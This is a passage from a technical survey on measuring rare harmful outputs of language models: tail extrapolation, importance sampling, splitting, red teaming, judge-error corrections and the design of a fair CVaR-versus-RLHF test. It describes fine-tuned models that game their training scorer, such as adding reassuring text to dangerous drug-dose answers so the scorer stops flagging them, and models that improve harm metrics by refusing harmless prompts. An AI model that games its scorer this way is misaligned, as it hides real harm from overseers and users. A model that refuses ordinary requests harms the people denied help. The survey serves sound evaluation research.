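Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They chose that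 example to show a large error, but underestimates for all eleven models are a serious warning.

Their analysis divides the forecast error into parts. One part is noise from fitting a line to a few random scores. With ten scores, this noise raises the forecast on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Another part comes from a tail that isn't straight, which can raise or lower the forecast.

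The third part arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose 0.3% of prompts are of a kind especially likely to cause failures. A test of 44 prompts has an 88% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 900 has a 93% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only the common prompts, and nothing in the test indicates that a worse kind exists. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built prompt sets with almost these proportions for one of their main experiments.

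A fixed safety margin would not correct all of these errors. On other WildChat measurements, such as response length, the forecasts were too high on average. For one offensive-word score, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000.

The errors also don't cancel when a tester compares two models. A fine-tuning method that made responses safer for common harmful requests but not for a rare kind would lower the test scores, and therefore the forecast, without changing the worst case in deployment. Tail-focused training changes the shape of the tail by design, so a lower forecast is weak evidence of a better worst case unless the tester checks the forecast on a much larger set of prompts.

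Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts.

They also prove that two prompt distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures, including KL divergence, and still have worst prompts that differ by any amount. Showing that test prompts resemble real ones overall is therefore not enough, but a limit on how much the tails differ would help. If prompts above each high risk level are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a tester can allow for the difference by using the forecast for 10 million prompts instead of the one for a million. In the earlier example,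 that would raise the forecast from 6.5% to 16%, which would still be subject to the usual forecasting errors.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation is unnecessary if the tester can observe rare failures more often and correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws responses from a second model $q$ that fails more often than the target model $\pi$. With $h(x,y)=1$ for a harmful response and 0 otherwise,

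$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)\right].$$

Suppose the target model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 responses, and the second model makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, so it fails half the time. Each harmful response from the second model then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 responses from the second model, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is $250/(5{,}000\times500)=0.0001$, which matches the target model's failure rate. With 500 responses from the target model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

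Real weights vary from response to response, so the savings are smaller than this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a version of the target as the second model, with its internal activations shifted to make harmful responses more likely. The researchers report that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

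Their check is convincing for failure rates near 1% but weaker for the rarest failures. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which would contain only one failure on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000. It also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures, so requests with very low failure rates were included only if they happened to produce one. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by sampling.

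Importance sampling can also fail without visible signs. Suppose half of a prompt's harmful responses are of a kind the second model almost never writes. The formula is still correct on average, because such a response would receive an enormous weight if it appeared. But it almost certainly won't appear in a sample of 500, so the estimate will be about half the true value and still look precise. A tester should report how much of the estimate comes from its largest weights and try more than one second model. The method also requires the probability the target assigns to each response, which outside testers often cannot obtain.

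To study how wording affects the estimated probability of harm, the researchers had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimates often changed by several powers of ten. For Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for its worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates can overstate the risk, but the researchers also sampled ordinary responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, and the results broadly agreed with those estimates. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk in a topic.

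They then combined importance sampling with extreme value theory to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen prompts, and report reliable predictions. Their task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and nearly all of its prompts reworded questions that also appeared in the test set.

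### Estimating rare failures over many prompts

The method above fixes the prompt and varies the response. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead vary the prompt and estimate how often a random one makes a small model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities are between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to establish these values, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

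Importance sampling over prompts gave the best results, but the main alternative, activation extrapolation, also beat ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation does not require any failing prompts. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This produces $n^2$ artificial activations from $n$ real prompts, and some of them may fall in the region where the failure occurs.

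The tests used models with one to four layers, artificial prompts and single-token outputs, so the ranking may not carry over to harmful responses from a large model. Even in 4.3 billion prompts, a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest events are rough.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how these methods fail. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over prompts often found no examples and estimated their probability as exactly zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate because it treats dependent parts as independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

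Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it also did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake when claiming that severe harm is rare, so the choice of method should depend on the direction of its errors as well as their size.

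The method is a form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. A tester might rate 1,000 prompts for severity and keep the worst 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce a new set of 1,000, all at or above the severity cutoff and with the same distribution as the original prompts above it. After four rounds, the set represents the worst 1 in 10,000 prompts. If 30% of this final set crosses the failure threshold, the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or 3 in 100,000. This takes a few thousand model calls, instead of the several hundred thousand that direct sampling would need.

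*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting to models that the tester can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates how often these models give extremely long or extremely repetitive responses to prompts made of tokens randomly generated from a separate model's vocabulary. The estimates changed considerably with the choice of that separate model, and the paper describes them as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

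Splitting also requires a score that rises gradually toward failure, as response length does. A harmful-or-harmless label gives every prompt below the threshold the same score, so there is no intermediate level for choosing which prompts to keep. To apply splitting to severe harm, a tester would need a scorer that can rank two harmless responses by how close they came to being harmful.

### Searching for failures

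*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. Adversarial search, often called red teaming, is a form of exploration. People or programs try many prompts, keep the ones that come closest to a failure, vary them and try again. Unlike splitting, the search does not track how likely each prompt was to begin with. A successful search shows that a failure exists and gives the developer an example to fix, but the prompt it found might occur in one conversation in a thousand or never.

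Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones because it covered the wrong prompts or stopped too early. An unsuccessful search also does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three would not apply even to a million failed attempts, because they are not a random sample of what users write.

Someone trying to misuse a model, though, will also search for prompts that work, so the frequency in ordinary conversations is not the main concern. A claim that fine-tuning made a model harder to misuse should therefore rest on a fresh search on each model, with equal effort. Reusing prompts that worked on the baseline biases the comparison against the baseline, for the same reason as in the example with 18 unlucky prompts. It can also miss new weaknesses in the fine-tuned model. Wu and Hilton note that training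 against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

When a search finds a failure, a tester can sometimes estimate how often it occurs in deployment by sampling ordinary prompts of the same kind. Suppose a search finds that a model gives dangerous answers to dosage questions in one language. If such questions make up 0.02% of real conversations and the model fails on 5% of a random sample of them, they cause about one failure in 100,000 conversations. The model's total failure rate must be at least that high, and could be much higher if the search missed other kinds of failure.

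## Correcting for errors in the reward model or judge

A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is much rarer than the mistakes of the classifiers and judges used to detect it. The sample sizes and intervals in the earlier sections assume that every score is correct. Scoring errors that barely change an average can still account for most of a tail estimate, because harmless responses vastly outnumber harmful ones, and wrongly scoring even a small share of them as harmful can produce more false positives than there are real harms.

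### False alarms at a low base rate

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are harmful. A scorer flags 90% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a test of 100,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The scorer is right about 99% of the responses, but only about 8% of those it flags are harmful. If fine-tuning halves the true rate of harmful responses, the flagged share falls from 1.09% to 1.04%, so a 50% reduction looks like one of only 4%. Detecting this change with 80% power would take about 840,000 responses per model, compared with 47,000 for a perfect scorer.

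The measured CVaR may not show the improvement at all. Suppose each flagged response is assigned a loss of 100 and every other response a loss of 0. False alarms then raise the mean loss by only about one point, from 0.1 to 1.09, but they raise the CVaR at 1% from 10 to 100 because flagged responses fill the whole tail. After fine-tuning, the true CVaR falls to 5, but the measured CVaR is still 100.

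Scores on a continuous scale have a similar problem. Suppose true costs follow a standard normal distribution, and the scorer adds independent noise drawn from the same distribution. The noise does not change the mean, but it raises the measured CVaR at 1% from 2.67 to 3.77. The responses in that measured tail have an average true cost of only 1.88, because noise pushed many of them into it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles judge errors in its daily estimates of how often users see prohibited content. The team calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their judge's prompt mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

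By the rule of three, showing that a scorer's false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless responses with no false flags.

### The correction for known error rates

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Let $p$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The expected flagged share $g$ combines correct flags and false alarms, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

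$$g=sp+f(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{g-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.01089-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)=0.001$, the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when $s=f$, because harmful and harmless responses are then equally likely to be flagged.

A tester has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting uncertainty. With $n$ scored responses, and a separate calibration set of $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful responses, the variance is approximately

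$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{g(1-g)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

When harm is rare, the middle term is usually the largest. With 100,000 scored responses and known error rates, the standard error is 0.037 percentage points, which is adequate for measuring a harm rate of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate is estimated from 1,000 labeled harmless responses, the standard error rises to 0.36 points, more than three times the harm rate.

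Even with unlimited scored responses, a 95% margin of ±0.05 percentage points would require about 200,000 labeled harmless responses. People could get the same margin by labeling 16,000 random responses and ignoring the scorer. The correction does poorly here because it subtracts a false-positive rate ten times larger than the harm rate, so a small relative error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimated harm rate.

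The estimate is also negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that this happens often and warns against treating the error rates as known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of review comments, so any flagged share below 3.2% gives an estimate of zero. In a safety test, a zero produced this way would not show that harm was absent.

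*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's normal-approximation confidence interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few artificial observations to each count.

### Error rates that differ between models

In a comparison of two models, the judge's errors cancel if it has the same error rates on both. Fine-tuning can make those rates differ, because it changes how a model writes and judges react to style.

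Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 0.1%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 1% for the baseline but 0.9% for the new model, perhaps because its refusals are shorter. The flagged shares are 1.09% and 0.99%. Correcting both with the baseline's error rates gives 0.1% for the baseline and −0.01% for the new model, so the new model seems to have eliminated harm even though both models have the same true harm rate. Detecting this difference in false-positive rates would take about 148,000 labeled harmless responses from each model.

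*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data, though in accuracy rather than harm. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points.

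Fiedler recommends reporting $J=s-f$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ between models, as warning signs. Both were bad in the biology test, where Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. These diagnostics are too coarse for rare harm. In the example with false-positive rates of 1% and 0.9%, the values of $J$ are 0.890 and 0.891, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Testers of rare harm should compare the false-positive rates directly.

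### Two-stage labeling

People can correct the scorer's errors far more efficiently if the scorer helps decide which responses they read. The tester scores everything, has people label all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest, and then weights the results. If people find $h_1$ harmful responses among the flagged ones and $h_0$ in a random sample of $m$ from the $N_0$ unflagged ones, the estimated rate over all $N$ responses is

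$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\left(h_1+\frac{N_0}{m}\,h_0\right).$$

In the first example, people would label the 1,089 flagged responses and find 90 harmful ones. They might also label 10,000 of the 98,911 unflagged responses and would expect to find one harmful response among them. Each harmful response in that sample counts as 9.9, because it also represents responses that nobody read.

The standard error of the harm rate among these 100,000 responses is 0.009 percentage points. With the same number of labels on randomly chosen responses, it would be 0.028 points, and matching the two-stage design would take about 53,000 labels, almost five times as many. If fewer than about 4,700 labels were available, labeling a sample of the flagged responses and weighting them accordingly would be more efficient than labeling all of them.

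Leaving out the unflagged sample is dangerous, as the next table shows, even though checking it takes a lot of work and finds few harmful responses. Each model gives 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, but the scorer catches the new model's harmful responses only half as often because of how they are phrased.

| | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and confirmed by people | 90 | 45 |
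| Harmful but not flagged | 10 | 55 |
| Expected in a sample of 10,000 unflagged responses | 1 | 5.6 |

A tester who labels only flagged responses would conclude that harm has halved. The unflagged sample gives an unbiased estimate of what the scorer missed, although 10,000 labels per model would often be too few to distinguish 1 from 5.6.

A small sample of unflagged responses gives weak assurance. If people label 2,000 of them and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is still 0.15% of all unflagged responses. That is about 148 harmful responses, in addition to the 90 already confirmed.

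*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which an automated judge flagged none of a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, but human review confirmed 23 defects. Labeling only the flagged conversations would have found none of these defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct for the missed defects either, because its estimate is zero or negative when nothing is flagged.

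Human labels have errors too, and weighting multiplies their effect. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless responses harmful, they will report about 10 false cases in a sample of 10,000. Each sampled response represents 9.9 responses, so those cases add about 99 to the estimate and roughly double it. A second reviewer should check every harmful label in the unflagged sample. Checking a random selection of the harmless labels would also show how often reviewers miss harm.

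The same weights give a corrected CVaR if people rate severity. The tester sorts the labeled responses from worst to mildest by human rating, adds up their weights until the total reaches $\alpha N$, and takes the weighted average of those ratings. Averaging human ratings over only the 1% of responses rated worst by the scorer would underestimate the true CVaR, because scorer errors leave some of the worst responses out of that group.

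### Methods that combine judge scores with human labels

In the simplest version of two-stage labeling, the scorer only divides responses into flagged and unflagged. Several recent methods use more of its output. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample, and the judge's scores on the remaining responses adjust the result. With $H$ for the human label and $A$ for the automatic one, the estimate in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) has the form

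$$\hat p=\lambda\,\bar A_{\text{unlabeled}}+\overline{(H-\lambda A)}_{\text{labeled}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. The second term measures the judge's error on responses that people have labeled, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, a version that chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, with separate labels for each model, at least found the right direction, with Gemma 14.9 points ahead. But its interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, still excluded the true gap of 4.8.

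Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a sample-size formula for a similar design. It depends on $R^2$, the share of variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. To match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings with $N$ judge ratings, a tester has people rate a random fraction $\pi$ of the responses, where

$$\frac{1}{n^*}=\frac{1}{N}\left[1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-R^2)\right].$$

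With an $R^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 would be without the judge. Adding more judge ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below $(1-R^2)n^*$, where $n^*$ is the number needed without the judge. In this case, the minimum is 60.

These savings almost disappear when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has an $R^2$ of about 0.07, because most of its flags are false. Using its scores to adjust an estimate from a random sample of human labels can therefore save at most about 7% of the labels. In the example with 100,000 responses, two-stage labeling with the same scorer saves almost 80%, because it uses the scores to choose which responses people read.

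Evidence from ordinary quality ratings also suggests that choosing which responses to label matters more than adjusting the estimate later. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind risk-conditioned fine-tuning, tested this on three datasets of human preferences in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They divided responses into ten groups by judge score and labeled the same fraction of each. Adjusting the estimate with the scores afterwards reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

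Labeling some groups more heavily brought larger gains on some datasets, but it could also increase the error when human ratings varied even though the judge was confident. Unequal sampling is necessary for rare harm because random sampling finds few cases. The possible increase in error is a reason to still include a substantial sample of the responses the judge considers safest.

Dobi and colleagues found the same tradeoff at Pinterest. They sample content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a minimum that gives every item some chance of selection, and then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability. In production, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, using the risk score in sampling narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times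 as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few low-risk items then had very large weights.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and use the human labels to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. When harm is rare, the restriction could exclude the judge's true error rates. The method starts from a uniform prior and keeps the error rates within a 75% interval. If the human-labeled sample contained no harmful responses, the middle 75% of that prior would limit sensitivity to between 12.5% and 87.5%, which excludes the sensitivity of the scorer in the examples above.

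### How reliable safety judges are

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 human-labeled responses, 50 safe and 50 unsafe.

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% |

If a false-positive rate of 12% applied to a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. The false-positive rate on ordinary conversations is probably lower, because these examples come from benchmarks of harmful requests. But with only 50 safe examples, even zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

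The researchers then had a language model rewrite the responses in different styles. Human labels barely changed, but when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. The same style raised LLaMA Guard 3's false-positive rate from 12% to 18%. A change in style can therefore make responses look safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, also found that superficial features influence safety judges, and that judges that agree more with people are not necessarily less affected by these features. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. This second study measured consistency without human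 reference labels, so it doesn't provide error rates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human audit. It covers five attack methods on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People labeled 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, apparently by swapping the harmful and harmless percentages.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

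Every response in the audit had already triggered one judge, so the harmless ones were those most likely to cause false alarms. The audit therefore doesn't show that safety judges are close to random in general. It also doesn't measure how often StrongREJECT missed harm, since people labeled none of the responses it had passed as safe. It does show that a flag is weak evidence in this setting. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt appeared to be the most successful, but it ranked last once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

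Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When three of the four were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Three of the judges were right in 17%, 30% and 23% of these cases, compared with 54%, 59% and 51% overall. A majority vote therefore removes much less error than it would if the judges' mistakes were independent.

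### Testing with the scorer used in training

Using the same scorer for training and testing adds another problem. A low-scoring response can leave the measured tail because it has improved or because it has changed in a way the scorer misjudges, and training rewards both changes equally.

When a system uses the same scorer to choose responses and to measure failures, the measured failure rate can fall far below the true one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a system that samples $N$ responses and returns one that the scorer approves. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, and the scorer approves 99% of safe responses and 20% of unsafe ones. The scorer rejects a single response 8.9% of the time, but it rejects all four of four samples only 0.006% of the time, so sampling four responses cuts the measured failure rate from 8.9% to 0.006%. About 2.2% of the returned responses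 are still unsafe, and more sampling cannot reduce that share because the scorer approves those responses.

Fine-tuning can be worse because it can also make misjudged responses more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a dangerous drug dose, and a cost model gives each a cost of 50 and all other answers a cost of 0. If fine-tuning teaches the model to add a reassuring sentence that lowers their cost to 0, the measured CVaR at 1% falls from 50 to 0. The true CVaR is still 50 because the answers still contain the dangerous dose.

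Tail-focused methods may be especially exposed to this, because they concentrate training on the lowest-scoring responses, where preference data provide little information about severity. There is little direct evidence on how accurate reward models are in this range. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that scores based on written criteria agreed with a reference judge on 66% to 70% of pairs of low-reward responses, compared with 50% for guessing. The low-reward responses were ordinary output from a weaker model, not rare harms, and the reference judge was also a model.

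When reward models select answers to problems with checkable solutions, wrong answers can earn high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so incorrect responses could make up most of the highest scorers. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found that the highest-scoring wrong answers were usually ones the model rarely gave. If safety scorers behave similarly, some rare harmful responses will score too well to appear in the measured tail.

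A reward model's published accuracy isn't enough to correct for its errors, because benchmarks test it on other models' outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that such accuracy may be misleading when those outputs differ substantially from those of the model being trained. Human labelers should therefore judge the finished model's own responses.

### What an independent judge can fix

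*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates training from testing by training models with several different reward models and measuring every result with another one, ArmoRM, which it treats as the true reward. The equivalent in a tail test is to calculate the CVaR or harm rate with a scorer that was not used in training or in choosing the final version of the model. If the tail improves greatly under the training scorer but barely under the new one, the model has probably learned to exploit the training scorer's mistakes.

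Training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting an independent judge's errors. But the judge will still produce false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when harm is rare, and its error rates can differ between the baseline and the new model. It may also make some of the same errors as the training scorer, as the judges in the human audit did. If both rate responses with a reassuring tone as safer, both will show an improvement when the model learns to sound reassuring.

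Human labels on a random sample of unflagged responses from each model can show whether training has taught the model to produce harmful responses that the scorer misses. If it has, the harm rate in that sample will rise even as the flagged share falls.

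## Designing a complete test of a tail-risk claim

Suppose a company fine-tunes two versions of a model that answers health questions. It trains one for CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ and the other with risk-neutral RLHF, and it claims that the CVaR version causes less severe harm. A tester with access to the training code wants to check the claim. Another tester could reasonably choose different rates, thresholds and margins from those in this example.

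Published guidance covers part of the work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends power analysis, checks of automated judges against human labels, and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which this claim needs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a draft that also concentrates on automated benchmarks. The training controls below were devised for this example and don't come from either document.

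### Turning the claim into a number

"Less severe harm" could mean that severe responses become rarer or that harmful responses become milder. This test uses the first meaning. Clinicians rate the harm $H$ of a response as 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (serious) or 3 (severe), where severe means that following the advice could cause death or lasting injury. The primary metric is the difference in the rate of severe responses, and the claim becomes

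$$\Delta=P_{\text{RLHF}}(H=3)-P_{\text{CVaR}}(H=3)>0.$$

CVaR at 1% is a secondary metric here because it would require assigning points to each severity level, such as 0, 1, 10 and 100. It still belongs in the test because the company trained for it. Liu and colleagues note that energy planners often use an $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01, so the company's 1% is at the strict end of that range.

The prompts are a random sample of real questions from users who agreed to share them. Each model answers each prompt once under the product's normal settings, so the test measures the pooled tail.

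The tester sets aside 10,000 prompts for tuning and 100,000 for the final test, keeping near-identical questions in the same set. The tester uses only the tuning prompts to make adjustments, such as rewording the judge's instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends separate sets, but suggests using 70–80% of the data for tuning as a starting point. This design puts most of the prompts in the final test because measuring rare harm requires a large sample. The tester then registers the plan, including the primary metric, before generating any responses to the final test prompts.

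### Building a fair baseline

Both versions should start from the same model and use the same training prompts and reward model. Even then, the CVaR version could have a better tail for reasons unrelated to risk aversion.

One possible reason is a general improvement in scores. Suppose harmfulness scores are normally distributed and the worst 0.2% of responses are severe. Lowering every score by only 0.21 standard deviations would halve the rate of severe harm without changing the distribution's shape. In the GPT-J experiment by Chaudhary and colleagues, the risk-averse model gained 0.40 points on hard prompts and 0.23 points over all prompts, so a uniform improvement could explain more than half of the gain on hard prompts.

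To control for this, the tester saves several checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) from each RLHF run. A cost model that neither method used in training then scores harmfulness on the tuning prompts, and the checkpoint whose mean score is closest to the CVaR model's becomes the baseline. The example allows a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Under the normal distribution above, that could still change the severe-harm rate by 15%, so the tester should report the remaining difference.

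The score used for matching has to vary among ordinary responses, so matching on the clinicians' harm points would be a mistake. If 0.2% of responses are severe and score 100 points, 0.5% score 10 and 2% score 1, the severe responses contribute 0.20 of the 0.27-point mean. Requiring equal means would come close to requiring equal rates of severe harm, which would hide the effect under test.

The test should separately control for how far each model has moved from the starting model, because a model that has moved further may have gained more from training. Using the same settings for both methods doesn't guarantee that their models move equally far. Chaudhary and colleagues gave both methods the same KL target, but their risk-averse algorithm adjusted the KL penalty using only the lowest-scoring completions. The tester should instead measure each model's KL divergence from the starting model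 over all responses to the tuning prompts.

A single RLHF checkpoint usually can't match the CVaR model on both mean and distance. Risk-neutral training optimizes the mean, so it should reach a given mean at a shorter distance. The tester therefore needs two baselines from each RLHF run, one with the same mean as the CVaR model and one at the same distance. If the CVaR model has less severe harm than both, neither a general improvement nor extra distance is likely to explain the difference.

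The comparison can also be unfair if one method gets more computing time. An algorithm that trains only on the worst 1% of its responses has to generate 12,800 responses to get 128 for one update. If RLHF generates 128 for each update, it uses far less computing time. The tester should give both methods the same total computing time, including the search for good settings, and let RLHF use the extra time for larger batches or longer training.

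Refusing more prompts is the easiest way to improve a harm tail. Suppose the RLHF model gives severely harmful answers to 0.2% of prompts, and the CVaR model behaves identically except that it refuses half of all prompts at random. Its severe-harm rate falls to 0.1%, though its answers are no safer. Dividing by the number of answered prompts would show that the rate is still 0.2%, but would understate the benefit of refusing only dangerous requests.

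The tester should report refusals separately for harmless and dangerous prompts, along with how helpful the answers are. In this example, the CVaR model may refuse at most 2 percentage points more harmless prompts than either baseline, and the whole 95% interval must fall within that limit. Clinicians should also rate refusals for harm, since refusing to help someone describing a heart attack could be dangerous.

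If the CVaR model exceeds the limit, the tester can add a filter to the RLHF model that refuses the prompts with the highest predicted risk, and set it so that both models refuse equally often. This requires no new responses, because the tester can replace the existing answers to those prompts with a standard refusal. If the filtered model has an equally low rate of severe harm, the company could get the same benefit without CVaR training.

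### Why three training runs are too few

Two runs of the same training method with different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the prompts and which responses the model samples. If we tested only one model per method, we could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from a lucky seed.

Suppose both methods have an average severe-harm rate of 0.2%, and the standard deviation between seeds is 30% of that rate. A tester compares one model from each method, using 100,000 responses per model. Even with perfect scoring, an analysis that allows only for sampling error would find a significant difference about 65% of the time.

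*What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts single-seed results for some measurements, such as speed over repeated batches, but not for a two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed affected results more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. It estimated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

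Three seeds are too few even to estimate reliably how much results vary between seeds. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting points for reinforcement learning, using three seeds for each, and the standard deviations were 0.19 and 1.08 points. If the true standard deviations were equal, a ratio at least that extreme would still occur about 6% of the time.

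Three seeds can be enough to detect a very large effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared ways of filtering training data for code generation, and the differences in failure rate were much larger than the variation between seeds. One condition had a failure rate of 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

This test uses ten pairs of runs. Each pair consists of one CVaR run and one RLHF run and has its own 10,000 final prompts, which both models answer. For $S$ pairs with $n$ prompts each, the variance of the average difference is

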